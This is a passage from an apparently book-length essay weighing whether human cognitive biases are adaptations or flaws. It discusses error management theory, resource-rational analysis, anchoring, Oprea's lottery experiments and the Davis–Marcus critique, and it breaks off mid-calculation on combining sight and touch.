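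The way researchers calculate the bias may also be part of the problem. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, describes two experiments by Jordann Brandner and colleagues, with 85 and 271 participants, in which both sexes tended to underestimate the interest shown in written scenarios. If the true level is 5, and men say 4.5 and women say 4, subtracting the true level gives −0.5 for men and −1 for women. Men seem more prone to overestimate because their score is higher, although they are closer to the truth. This can't explain the speed-meeting result, because the men's average there was above zero. The understatement that Perilloux and Kurzban found might explain it.

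There is good evidence that men's estimates of women's sexual interest exceed what women report, at least among American students. Perilloux (2015) found a smaller difference in Spain, Chile and France. It is much less clear that men hold false beliefs, or that natural selection produced such beliefs. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (2026), a recent review, still lists evolutionary, cognitive and sociocultural explanations side by side.

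### Acting cautiously without a false belief

McKay and Efferson's main objection applies to the whole theory. Under the formula, an animal should act on a small probability, and it can do that while knowing exactly how small the probability is. They imagine a man who correctly believes that 2 per cent of women would welcome his advances. If missing a chance is 99 times as bad for him as a rebuff, his threshold is 1 per cent, so he approaches every woman he meets, knowing that 98 per cent of them will reject him.

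A false belief can also do harm that a low threshold doesn't. Suppose Nesse's animal hears a noise with a 2 per cent chance of being a lion. By staying, it would lose 200 calories on average, so it should run, which uses only 100. Now suppose it is carrying meat worth 5,000 calories, which it would have to drop to escape. An animal with accurate beliefs stays with the meat. An animal that puts the chance of a lion at 60 per cent would have been right to run in the first case, but here it expects to lose 6,000 calories by staying, so it drops the meat and runs when it should have stayed.

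An animal with accurate beliefs and the right threshold therefore does at least as well as one with biased beliefs, and often better. For natural selection to favour a biased belief, something must prevent the animal from combining accurate beliefs with the right threshold. McKay and Efferson suggest that the neural circuitry for accurate probabilities may require too many resources. If so, the direction of the remaining error matters. An animal would do best to estimate correctly when an approaching object will arrive and then get ready early, but if its brain can't make the correct estimate, it is better to expect the object too soon than too late.

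The animal might also have only a crude rule for acting on its beliefs. If it runs only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, but running is worthwhile at a 1 per cent chance, it will do better if it exaggerates small dangers. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives several reasons why selection might have produced biased beliefs rather than a better rule. A bias may use fewer resources, work faster or be easier to evolve from existing machinery, or it may lie on a local fitness peak that the population can't leave.

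Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, modelled one constraint of this kind. Members of a group learn from experience how much to invest in a shared project, but their learning responds only to immediate rewards. Over several rounds, others partly make up for anyone who invests too little, so investing less has a benefit that a learner doesn't notice. In the model, individuals evolve to overestimate the cost of investing, which leads them to invest less.

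A bias of this kind compensates for a fault in learning or decision-making without removing it, which is how Ely defines a kludge. A false belief can therefore be an adaptation and still be a patch on a clumsy design, so showing that a bias is useful isn't enough to refute Minsky.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) also distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes. They accept that biased beliefs can be optimal, but think theorists need to study how the constraints on decision-making evolved instead of assuming them.

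Experimenters could also do more to separate belief from behaviour. In 2009 Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other items in a computer game and guess after each attempt whether the next would succeed. People expected successes to come in runs, as they often do when fruit grows in clumps. The game paid the same for every correct guess, so a difference in payoffs could not explain the guesses. But the sequence was random, and McKay and Efferson point out that every way of guessing would have earned the same on average. They suggest telling people in advance that there will be 50 successes and 50 failures in random order. If the first two attempts succeed, only 48 of the remaining 98 will, so anyone who then bets on a third success is probably acting on a false belief.

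### Overconfidence in a contest

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed in 2011 that overconfidence evolved through contests over resources. In their model, two individuals can each claim a prize worth *b*. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each individual claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger, but it can't judge its rival's strength exactly. An overconfident individual loses some fights it should have avoided, but it also takes prizes that a hesitant rival leaves unclaimed and doesn't back down from rivals it can beat.

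Overconfidence evolves in the model if the prize is valuable enough. Johnson and colleagues give the condition as *b*/*c* > 3/2 if errors about a rival's strength take only two values, and *b*/*c* > 0.7 if they vary continuously. Individuals must also be somewhat uncertain about who would win, since one that knew the outcome of every fight would gain nothing from overconfidence.

Suppose a prize is worth 6 points and a fight over it takes away 2, win or lose. If a fight is certain, an individual with a 40 per cent chance of winning gains 0.4 × 6 − 2 = 0.4 points on average, so it should claim the prize although it will probably lose. Under the model's rule, it would not claim the prize unless it were overconfident enough to think itself the stronger.

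But an individual that judged its chances accurately could simply fight whenever they were better than *c*/*b*, which here is one in three. Johnson and Fowler prove that their overconfident individuals behave like rational ones who have full information and include a "risk premium" in every decision. They consider it an advantage that overconfidence achieves this with less information. But overconfidence is useful in their model only because the decision rule ignores the size of the prize. Marshall and colleagues, writing after the model appeared, thought that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict were still incomplete.

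Experiments give the proposal limited support. In a wargame that Johnson and others ran in 2006, players were overconfident about their success, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Overconfidence seems to make people more willing to fight, as the model requires, but the experiment couldn't show that they or their ancestors benefited from it.

### Reasoning in order to argue

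Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that confirmation bias is useful too. They think human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge their arguments. Someone who wants to win an argument should look for points that support their own side, as a lawyer does, and leave the other side to find the objections. On this view, people reason poorly when alone because nobody is there to object.

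Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, but a consonant behind the 4 would not break the rule.

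David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9 per cent of the individuals solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, only about 40 per cent of such groups will contain someone who can, so the result can't be explained just by each group following its cleverest member. But 9 per cent of 32 is only three students. If the true figure were 20 per cent, about 70 per cent of groups would contain a solver, which would explain most of the groups' success.

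People also judge arguments more strictly when they come from someone else. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. They then showed participants one of their own arguments as if it were another participant's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument. People were also more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. These results fit the theory, which predicts that people will be careless with their own arguments and careful with other people's.

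Still, people may get Wason's puzzle wrong because they choose whatever the rule mentions, rather than because of confirmation bias. When the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on its back, most people again choose E and 4, and this time they are right. Some psychologists think the usual choice is a sensible way to look for information.

The larger difficulty is that group discussion would help people whatever reasoning evolved for. Two accountants will catch more mistakes than one, but that doesn't mean arithmetic evolved for use in pairs. Confirmation bias can also make someone less persuasive, because a speaker who hasn't thought of the obvious objection will have no answer to it. Wason's puzzle, moreover, has a solution that one group member can demonstrate to the others. In discussions of politics, people who already agree often end up with more extreme views.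 Mercier and Sperber can explain this by the absence of disagreement, but then arguing improves people's beliefs only in groups where someone disagrees.

### When the environment changes

Evolutionary mismatch is a separate claim from error management. According to error management theory, a false alarm can be part of the best available policy, even in the environment where the alarm evolved. Mismatch means that the policy was once good but no longer is. *Evolutionary psychiatry* treats anxiety as a case of both. Natural selection made the alarm sensitive, and modern life is much safer, so the number of false alarms, already high, has increased.

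By the threshold formula, running is no longer worthwhile if the noise that once meant a lion 2 per cent of the time now does so once in 10,000 times, because running then uses 100 calories to save an average of one. An animal that learned the new odds would stop running, so there would be a mismatch only if the animal responded to the noise itself and kept running. People's fears seem to be partly inflexible in this way. As Haselton and Nettle point out, people learn to fear snakes and spiders more readily than guns, cars or electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous.

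A laboratory can also be a mismatched environment. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) notes that experiments on decision-making usually take place in highly simplified settings, unlike the complex world in which animals evolved. A rule that works well in that world may look irrational in the experiment.

The argument risks explaining any bias, because researchers can call a helpful bias an adaptation and say that a harmful one used to help. They need separate evidence of how much harm the errors did in the past, but such evidence is scarce for most human habits.

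### Adaptation or story?

In 1979, Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists tended to replace one failed adaptive explanation with another, and often accepted an explanation merely because it was plausible. The spandrels in their paper's title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. They exist only because round arches leave gaps, though those in St Mark's in Venice hold such fine mosaics that they might seem to be the purpose of the design. Traits can similarly be by-products. Some researchers think, for example, that belief in gods is a by-product of a tendency to suspect that someone is behind any unexplained event.

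The speed-meeting study came close to what Gould and Lewontin described. Perilloux, Easton and Buss had predicted that attractive men would overestimate women's interest more, because they can easily find another partner if one rejects them. Men who thought themselves attractive did overestimate it more, but men whose bodies women rated as attractive overestimated it less. The researchers then suggested that less desirable men might have an adaptation for positive illusions. They said this needed testing, but they had now drawn explanations for opposite results from error management theory.

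Johnson and colleagues make the theory even harder to refute by suggesting that it can account for "most if not all" psychological biases. They reason that two kinds of error have almost never done exactly the same harm. That is probably true, but it means nearly any bias will fit the theory unless the theory also predicts the bias's size and direction.

The biologist Ernst Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin in 1983 that asking what a trait is for has led to many discoveries. He thought biologists should try every adaptive explanation before attributing a trait to chance, because nobody can prove directly that chance produced it. Evolutionary psychologists add that their hypotheses predict new findings. For example, Haselton and Buss predicted women's doubts about commitment before anyone had measured them. In *Adaptive rationality* (2009), Haselton and colleagues also allow that a bias may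 be a by-product, a result of the experimental method or a real flaw.

New predictions are better evidence than explanations after the fact, but they can come true for other reasons. Women may have learned to doubt men's commitment from their own experience or their friends'. Van Eyghen (2022), in *Cognitive Bias*, contrasts the view that biases are innate, or emerge as people mature, with the view that people acquire them during their lives. A questionnaire for adult students can't show which view is right.

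Comparisons between species are more informative. Many animals that feel ill after eating a food avoid it for a long time, even if the food was harmless. This makes sense for an animal that eats many things, some of them poisonous, because it loses only one food by being wrong. The aversion would be useless to an animal with a single food that is always fresh, such as a vampire bat, which drinks blood from living hosts. John Ratcliffe and colleagues reported in 2003 that vampire bats don't form such aversions. The bias is missing in a species that would have no use for it, which is hard to explain if it is just a general weakness in how animals learn.

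Researchers have no evidence this clear for most human biases, partly because we have no close relatives that live without rivals, mates or arguments. Researchers could still vary the penalty for each error and ask people to bet on what they believe, to check whether the bias is in their beliefs or only in their actions. If people adjusted their actions to the new penalties and their bets stayed accurate, there would be no false belief to explain by natural selection.

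## The argument that biases come from using limited computation well

Thinking uses time and effort that a person could spend on something else, so a slightly wrong answer may be worth accepting if the right one would take too long to find. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a mind *resource-rational* if it makes the best possible use of its limited time and computing power. Their paper *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) explains many well-known biases in this way. They think it is too early to conclude, as they say Marcus and others do, that people are fundamentally irrational.

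Gigerenzer claims that ignoring information can improve a prediction even when time is unlimited. Lieder and Griffiths need only the weaker claim that a shortcut can be better even if a slower method is more accurate, because the gain in accuracy may not justify the extra thinking.

### The best rule a brain can run

In symbols, the resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest value of

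E[*u*(result)] − E[cost],

among all the heuristics that the person's brain can carry out. The first term is the average benefit of the judgments or decisions that the heuristic leads to. The second is the average cost of the time and mental effort it takes. E means an average over the situations the person might face.

Suppose a shopper needs a kettle and can choose one in three ways. The table gives invented figures for each, valuing her time first at 30 cents a minute and then at 10 cents.

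| Method | Average value of kettle | Minutes | Net value at 30 cents | Net value at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the nearest | $20 | 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Take the first that is good enough | $27 | 4 | $25.80 | $26.60 |
| Compare them all | $30 | 20 | $24.00 | $28.00 |

If her time is worth 30 cents a minute, she should stop at the first kettle that is good enough, a strategy Simon called satisficing. If it is worth only 10 cents, she should compare them all. A method that required her to calculate every kettle's chance of breaking down would not be in the table, because she couldn't carry it out.

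Lieder and Griffiths took this standard from computer science, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, but nothing physical could meet the standard of perfect consistency that Cherniak described.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good rules for most decisions, so the shopper can follow a rule instead of working out the table herself, which would take longer than comparing the kettles. They don't expect the rules to be perfect, because evolution and experience provide limited information about the world. A rule may also be a compromise between several environments, including past ones.

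To apply the idea, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which procedures the brain might use to approximate that solution, what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they disagree, revise the description of the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

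Anderson's rule for when to stop searching memory has the same form, and Lieder and Griffiths count it as the first application of the idea in psychology.

The method has also led to the discovery of a strategy that psychologists had not described before. Lieder and others wrote a program that works out resource-rational strategies automatically, and gave it a task in which people choose between several bets. The payoffs are hidden, and looking at each one takes a click. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the program's best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet whose payoff was high enough. This combines satisficing with take-the-best. In a follow-up experiment, people used the strategy specifically in the kind of problem where it is best.

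In research on planning, people scored about 86 per cent of the best possible result when decision quality was weighed against time spent, even though their steps matched the ideal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

### Deciding on one sample

If one of two buttons pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the best policy is to press the first every time. People usually press it about 70 per cent of the time instead, which is called probability matching. Someone who does this wins 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 per cent for always pressing the first button.

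In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that this apparent mistake may result from a good way of saving time. They suppose that people decide by imagining possible outcomes, or mental samples. Someone choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport might picture one plausible state of the traffic and take whichever route is faster in it. If the bridge is faster with probability 0.7, it will be faster in 70 per cent of the imagined cases, so a person who imagines one case per trip will take the bridge 70 per cent of the time, matching the probability.

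More samples improve the decision, but slowly. Let *p* be the probability that the better option turns out to be right, and *q* the probability that most of the samples favour it. The chance of deciding correctly is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.7, one sample gives a *q* of 0.7 and a 58 per cent chance of being right. Three samples raise *q* to 0.784 but the chance of being right to only 61 per cent. Even unlimited samples would raise that chance to only 70 per cent, because the better option is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

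Suppose someone makes such decisions all day and earns a point for each correct one. Imagining a case takes one second, and carrying out a decision takes 20.

| Samples | Correct | Seconds per decision | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 90 |
| 1 | 58% | 21 | 99 |
| 3 | 61% | 23 | 96 |
| 5 | 63% | 25 | 91 |

Taking one sample earns the most here because the benefit of a second or third sample doesn't make up for the delay to the next decision. If carrying out a decision took less than about 6 seconds, guessing at random and moving on would be better. If it took more than about 34 seconds, three samples would be better than one.

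These limits depend on the penalty for mistakes. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns nothing on average, and three samples are better than one once an action takes about 4 seconds. A person also seldom knows *p* in advance. Vul and colleagues averaged over all its possible values and found that, when a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains, one sample is best if an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. Lieder and Griffiths put this limit at three times. With the same averaging, a person is right 67 per cent of the time with one sample, 70 per cent with three and 75 per cent with unlimited samples, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

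Vul and colleagues were also defending the idea that human thought is a form of Bayesian inference. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had asked people to make predictions, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to those of a Bayesian who knew the real range of baking times. But Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out that individuals who each knew only a few examples could produce the same averages when their answers were combined. They regarded this as a different theory from the Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues replied that a Bayesian with little time should use very few samples.

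That reply assumes people can draw samples with the right probabilities. To imagine traffic jams as often as they occur, a driver must already have learned a lot about traffic and must recall it without bias. The driver must therefore do much of the difficult work before drawing the first sample. Critics made a similar objection about ranking the cues for take-the-best.

The theory has some independent support. It predicts that people will think longer when more is at stake, and in experiments people do move from probability matching towards always choosing the better option as payments increase.

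Sampling may also explain part of the availability heuristic. If a nervous passenger pictures only a few flights, in proportion to how common each kind is, he will almost certainly not picture a crash. Since a crash matters far more than a late arrival, it can make sense to consider extreme outcomes more often than they occur. Lieder (2020) argues from such models that availability biases don't prove that people are irrational. On this account, the passenger overestimates the danger because he has only a few samples and uses them on the outcomes that matter most.

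### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Someone guessing the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest may start from 100 degrees and adjust downwards. Tversky and Kahneman thought people adjust too little in such cases. Lieder and Griffiths argue that the person may be right to stop early.

*Pause before action* describes how their model works and applies it to a new task. In the model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. The person is more likely to accept the change if the new value is more plausible than the old one, but sometimes accepts a less plausible value. With enough steps, the starting point would no longer affect the estimate. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to sample from distributions that are too complicated to calculate directly.

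A simplified calculation shows why it may be best to stop adjusting while some error remains. Suppose the anchor is 40 units from the truth and each adjustment halves the remaining error on average. A person loses one point for each unit of error left and 4 points for each adjustment, or 8 points per adjustment if they are in more of a hurry.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost at 4 points each | Total cost at 8 points each |
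|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 34.5 |

The first person should stop after three adjustments and the second after two. Both answers will be too close to the anchor, but the added accuracy wouldn't be worth the extra thought. If people don't know how far off the anchor is and make the same number of adjustments every time, anchors farther from the correct answer will also leave larger errors, as they do in experiments.

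The calculation implies that people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, varied the two penalties separately and let people take as long as they liked over each estimate. People responded to both penalties as predicted, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters supplied it. This is better evidence than fitting the model to a known bias, because someone who simply couldn't adjust any further would not have responded to the penalties.

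The model accounts for ten known features of anchoring. For example, paying people for accuracy affects anchoring differently when they produced the anchor themselves than when an experimenter gave it to them.

Some psychologists doubt that people adjust from anchors at all. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment, and reports of anchoring by numbers shown too briefly to notice. Considering a number may instead bring to mind facts that fit it, such as Chicago's skyscrapers when the number suggested for the city's population is very high. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, also found no evidence that people move in one direction from the anchor until they reach a plausible answer. That result counts most directly against the traditional account, since in Lieder's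 model the estimate can move in either direction. But even in that model, the estimate should on average move away from an implausible anchor over time.

Studies of individual people have given mixed results. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that mentally tired people adjusted less in an earlier experiment, but that waking people in the middle of the night did not make them more prone to anchoring. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, found that intelligence had little to do with anchoring overall. But among the more reflective participants, the more intelligent were less affected, as we would expect if adjusting takes effort and some people find it easier.

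Even if people do adjust and stop at the right moment, the model explains only why someone who starts from 65 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment ends up too high. It doesn't explain why they would start there when they know a wheel produced the number. A better starting point, such as a rough guess at how many African countries there are, would reduce both the error and the number of adjustments. Defending the brain's design would require showing that finding a better starting point takes more effort than it saves.

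### Risk or arithmetic?

Prospect theory describes how people overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, but it doesn't explain why. The economist Ryan Oprea thinks much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* with tasks that required the same arithmetic but involved no risk.

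Participants saw a description of 100 boxes. For example, 90 might contain $25 and 10 contain nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average value of all 100 boxes. The mirror in this example is therefore worth exactly $22.50, and anyone who prefers a smaller sum is making a mistake, however much they dislike risk.

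In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. Their valuations of both showed the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman had found, and on average the pattern was 97 per cent as strong for the mirrors as for the lotteries.

Oprea also found something like loss aversion. If half the boxes contain a loss of $10 and half a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain. But participants typically wanted gains well above $10 before they would accept such a mirror instead of nothing. This apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong as with real gambles.

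People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from the average payoff with lotteries (a correlation of 0.68). Oprea would expect people whose choices reflected only their taste for risk to show the usual pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14 per cent of participants did so.

A simple rule could produce the fourfold pattern without any attitude to risk. Suppose someone who distrusts their own arithmetic values a gamble at 60 per cent of its calculated value plus 40 per cent of the middle of its range. If the prize is $25, the middle is $12.50, so they value a 10 per cent chance of winning at $6.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at $18.50 instead of $22.50. The same rule makes an unlikely loss seem worse than it is and a likely loss seem less bad than it is. The rule may even be sensible, since moving an unreliable calculation towards a typical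 value often makes it more accurate on average.

However, careless answers also tend towards the middle. In a comment on Oprea's paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one mistake on questions that checked whether they understood the task. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

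Uri Simonsohn reported on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 21 per cent of people in Oprea's experiments gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier research. Someone who picks values at random will usually overvalue the 10 per cent chance, because most of the scale lies above $2.50, and undervalue the 90 per cent chance, because most of the scale lies below $22.50. Careless people would do this with both lotteries and mirrors, which could also explain the correlation.

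In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to teach the task, and that people made fewer mistakes as they went through them. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries are still correlated.

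The reply shows that the pattern isn't confined to people who failed the questions. But it doesn't rule out carelessness, because a minority of random answers would move the average in the same direction, and 12 per cent of people who made no mistakes on the questions still gave incoherent answers. A choice between two options is a better test, since random answers would split evenly instead of imitating prospect theory. Two researchers have tried this, with conflicting results. Oprea reports that Ferdinand Vieider found almost identical choices for lotteries and mirrors, while Simonsohn reports that George Wu, a co-author of the critical comment, found large differences.

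In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) objects to Oprea's conclusion rather than his data. Kahneman and Tversky never said that their curves applied only to risk. They based the curves on general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature, and regarded the resulting choices as irrational. So if the same pattern appears without risk, that supports prospect theory, and complexity may partly explain the pattern. In a shorter reply to the blog post, Oprea denies that he wanted to replace prospect theory with complexity and says his evidence concerns what the theory describes.

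*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) proposes that people value a lottery at its expected utility minus λ*C*, where *C* is the lottery's complexity and λ is how much the person dislikes complexity. (This λ is unrelated to loss aversion.) Lieder and Griffiths's formula also subtracts a penalty, but for the way of thinking a person uses rather than for the complexity of the lottery. A dislike of complexity can't produce the fourfold pattern by itself, because it would lower the value of long shots as well as near-certainties. Complexity also explains little unless researchers specify how to measure it. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) shows that different measures lead to different predictions about insurance with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays.

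### Davis and Marcus's objections

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to Lieder and Griffiths in a commentary, *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations* (2020). Davis and Marcus describe believers in optimal thought as "in the midst of a strategic retreat". Having failed to show that human thinking is optimal, they say, these researchers now call it optimal within limits. Davis and Marcus think this claim becomes meaningless if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, because every brain does what its own structure allows, so even a kludge would count as optimal.

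Lieder and Griffiths reply that they never set out to prove people rational. They assume optimality because it helps them choose among the many mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour, and they accept that people may be far from rational in some situations. This is a reasonable defence of their method, but it makes the method less useful against Marcus. If optimality is an assumption used to generate models, it can't also be evidence that the brain is well designed, so that evidence has to come from models whose predictions succeed.

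Davis and Marcus add that most of us can remember being too impatient to think and suffering serious consequences we could have foreseen. Lieder and Griffiths had suggested that people mostly hold irrational beliefs about matters that don't affect them, such as astronomy. Davis and Marcus reply that this can't explain drunk driving, or the hundreds of people who have died while taking selfies.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that such examples don't refute resource rationality, because even a good rule for deciding how much to think will sometimes lead to too little thought or too much. They judge the rule by how well it works on average. Their logic is sound. People take so many selfies that a few hundred deaths don't by themselves show that the usual level of caution is too low. Drunk driving is harder to defend this way, because its dangers are familiar and the driver needs very little thought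 to recognise them. But the defence depends on average results, which nobody has measured for decisions like these.

On memory, Davis and Marcus repeat Marcus's example of the forgotten ripcord and add that pilots need checklists. They also point out that people can train themselves to remember far more than usual. With the method of loci, for instance, a person imagines placing each item along a familiar route and later retraces the route in their mind. So the brain's neurons must be capable of better recall than we normally get from them. A general appeal to limited resources also doesn't explain why we can recognise hundreds of faces from school decades later but forget a ten-digit passport number.

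Lieder and Griffiths agree that neural capacity alone can't explain these failures. They suggest that evolution adapted memory to problems such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, at the expense of tasks like memorising numbers. The method of loci fits this suggestion, because it turns a list into a journey. Davis and Marcus's other example, forgetting where one parked three hours earlier, is a poor fit, because finding one's way back to something is a task that memory should be good at. Lieder and Griffiths could say that a car park with identical rows is unlike any ancestral landscape, but they would then be relying on evolutionary mismatch as well as limited computation.

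Lieder and Griffiths also listed confirmation bias among the biases that rational models explain. Davis and Marcus object that the models cover only a narrow version, the habit of testing outcomes that one's current theory predicts. This can be the best strategy for testing a law that has no exceptions. But confirmation bias usually also means noticing, believing and remembering whatever supports one's opinion. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked and forgets all the evidence against it isn't following that strategy. Davis and Marcus are right that the models don't show this broader habit to be rational.

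They also accuse Lieder and Griffiths of confirmation bias for collecting cases that fit their theory. Lieder and Griffiths reply that they included studies in which people fell short of the ideal. They admit that researchers might publish their successes and not their failures, but say they have seen no evidence of this.

Davis and Marcus's most damaging charge is that a determined theorist can always excuse an error "if only the right resource-limitation can be found". Lieder and Griffiths's method allows this, because in its fifth step researchers revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails. In another commentary on the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that models of different topics assume different limits, such as time, memory or attention. They want every model to use the same measure, the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths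 think this measure would suit limits on what the brain can represent, but not limits on how much it can do with a representation.

### Thinking for too long

Some people think for longer than they should, which laziness can't explain. In a standard experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and say whether more are going left or right. They can answer whenever they like, and earn a reward for each correct answer until time runs out. Psychologists model each person as keeping a running total of the evidence and answering when one side is far enough ahead.

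The next table gives an invented example. Each glimpse of the dots takes a tenth of a second and indicates the correct direction 70 per cent of the time. Trials are separated by a gap of 1.5 seconds.

| Lead required before answering | Correct | Average glimpses | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 26.0 |

A person who waits for a lead of three makes fewer mistakes than one who waits for two, but earns less. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen, who found that people tend to make this error, gathering more evidence than would maximize their reward. This contradicts the common view that people decide too quickly, but it also departs from resource rationality.

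Perhaps the participants dislike being wrong, so a mistake is worse for them than just losing the reward. This is plausible, but it is another assumption added after the fact. To support it, an experimenter would have to measure how much each person dislikes mistakes in some other task, and then show that the people who dislike them most are also the most cautious.

### Deciding how long to think

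A family choosing a holiday could keep looking for another hour, but working out whether that is worthwhile takes thought too. Bhui and colleagues described the same endless regress in choosing between rules.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes meta-reasoning, a term from computer science, as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. Doing it perfectly is usually harder than solving the original problem, because the value of one step of thought depends on all the steps that might follow. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed a shortcut, in which people compare the time and effort the next step takes with the improvement they expect from that step alone. In a later experiment, this rule predicted how people searched for information, including where they searched badly. But people who follow it can stop too soon when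 two steps are useful only together, such as checking the price of a flight and then of the hotel.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that people choose between heuristics by following rules supplied by evolution and learning, so they don't have to solve the endless regress themselves. This is logically sound, since a thermostat can switch the heating off at a good moment without calculating when to do so. But the argument then depends on evolution and learning having found good rules, despite the trap in Ely's model and the problem of late or misleading feedback. Lieder and Griffiths accept that what has already evolved affects what can evolve next, and say their approach should take more account of this.

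### What would count against the theory

No single experiment could refute the general method, because a researcher can always try another model, but particular models are easier to refute. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers should ideally measure the brain's limits separately, such as how fast a person performs a simple mental operation or how much they can hold in memory. If that isn't possible, they should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. The experiments on penalties for time and error met the second standard, at least in part. If people had adjusted their estimates by the same amount whatever the penalties, that would have been strong evidence against the resource-rational account of anchoring.

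Another possible test is to teach people a new rule that takes no more time or effort than their usual one and see whether it gives better results across the situations they normally face. If it did, and people hadn't found it despite plenty of practice in such situations, their old habit would not have been resource-rational. Lieder and his colleagues could run this test, since they already use computers to discover heuristics and teach them to people. They would have to count the effort of learning the rule and use a fair sample of everyday decisions. So far, researchers have applied the method only to simple laboratory tasks.

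Even if such tests succeed, Minsky's bet could still be right. Resource rationality takes the brain as given, and a person can make excellent use of a slow, badly built computer. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that one could also ask whether evolution should have given us better brains. To answer that, researchers would need to compare what neurons achieve with the energy and space they use.

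## How close perception and neural tissue come to a measured optimum

Researchers can calculate the best possible result for some perceptual tasks and some features of nervous tissue before they look at what the brain does. This makes the dispute easier to settle, because nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. The brain does extremely well on some of these tests and surprisingly badly on others.

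### Combining sight and touch

Suppose someone judges the height of a small ridge by looking at it while holding it between finger and thumb. Sight and touch each provide an estimate with some random error. If the two errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the most precise estimate is a weighted average, in which each sense has a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

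weight of sight = (1/variance of sight) / (1/variance of sight + 1/variance of touch).

If the variance is 1 for sight and 4 for touch, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A ridge that looks 56 mm high and feels 51 mm high is then most likely about 55 mm high. The variance of the combined estimate is

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8,

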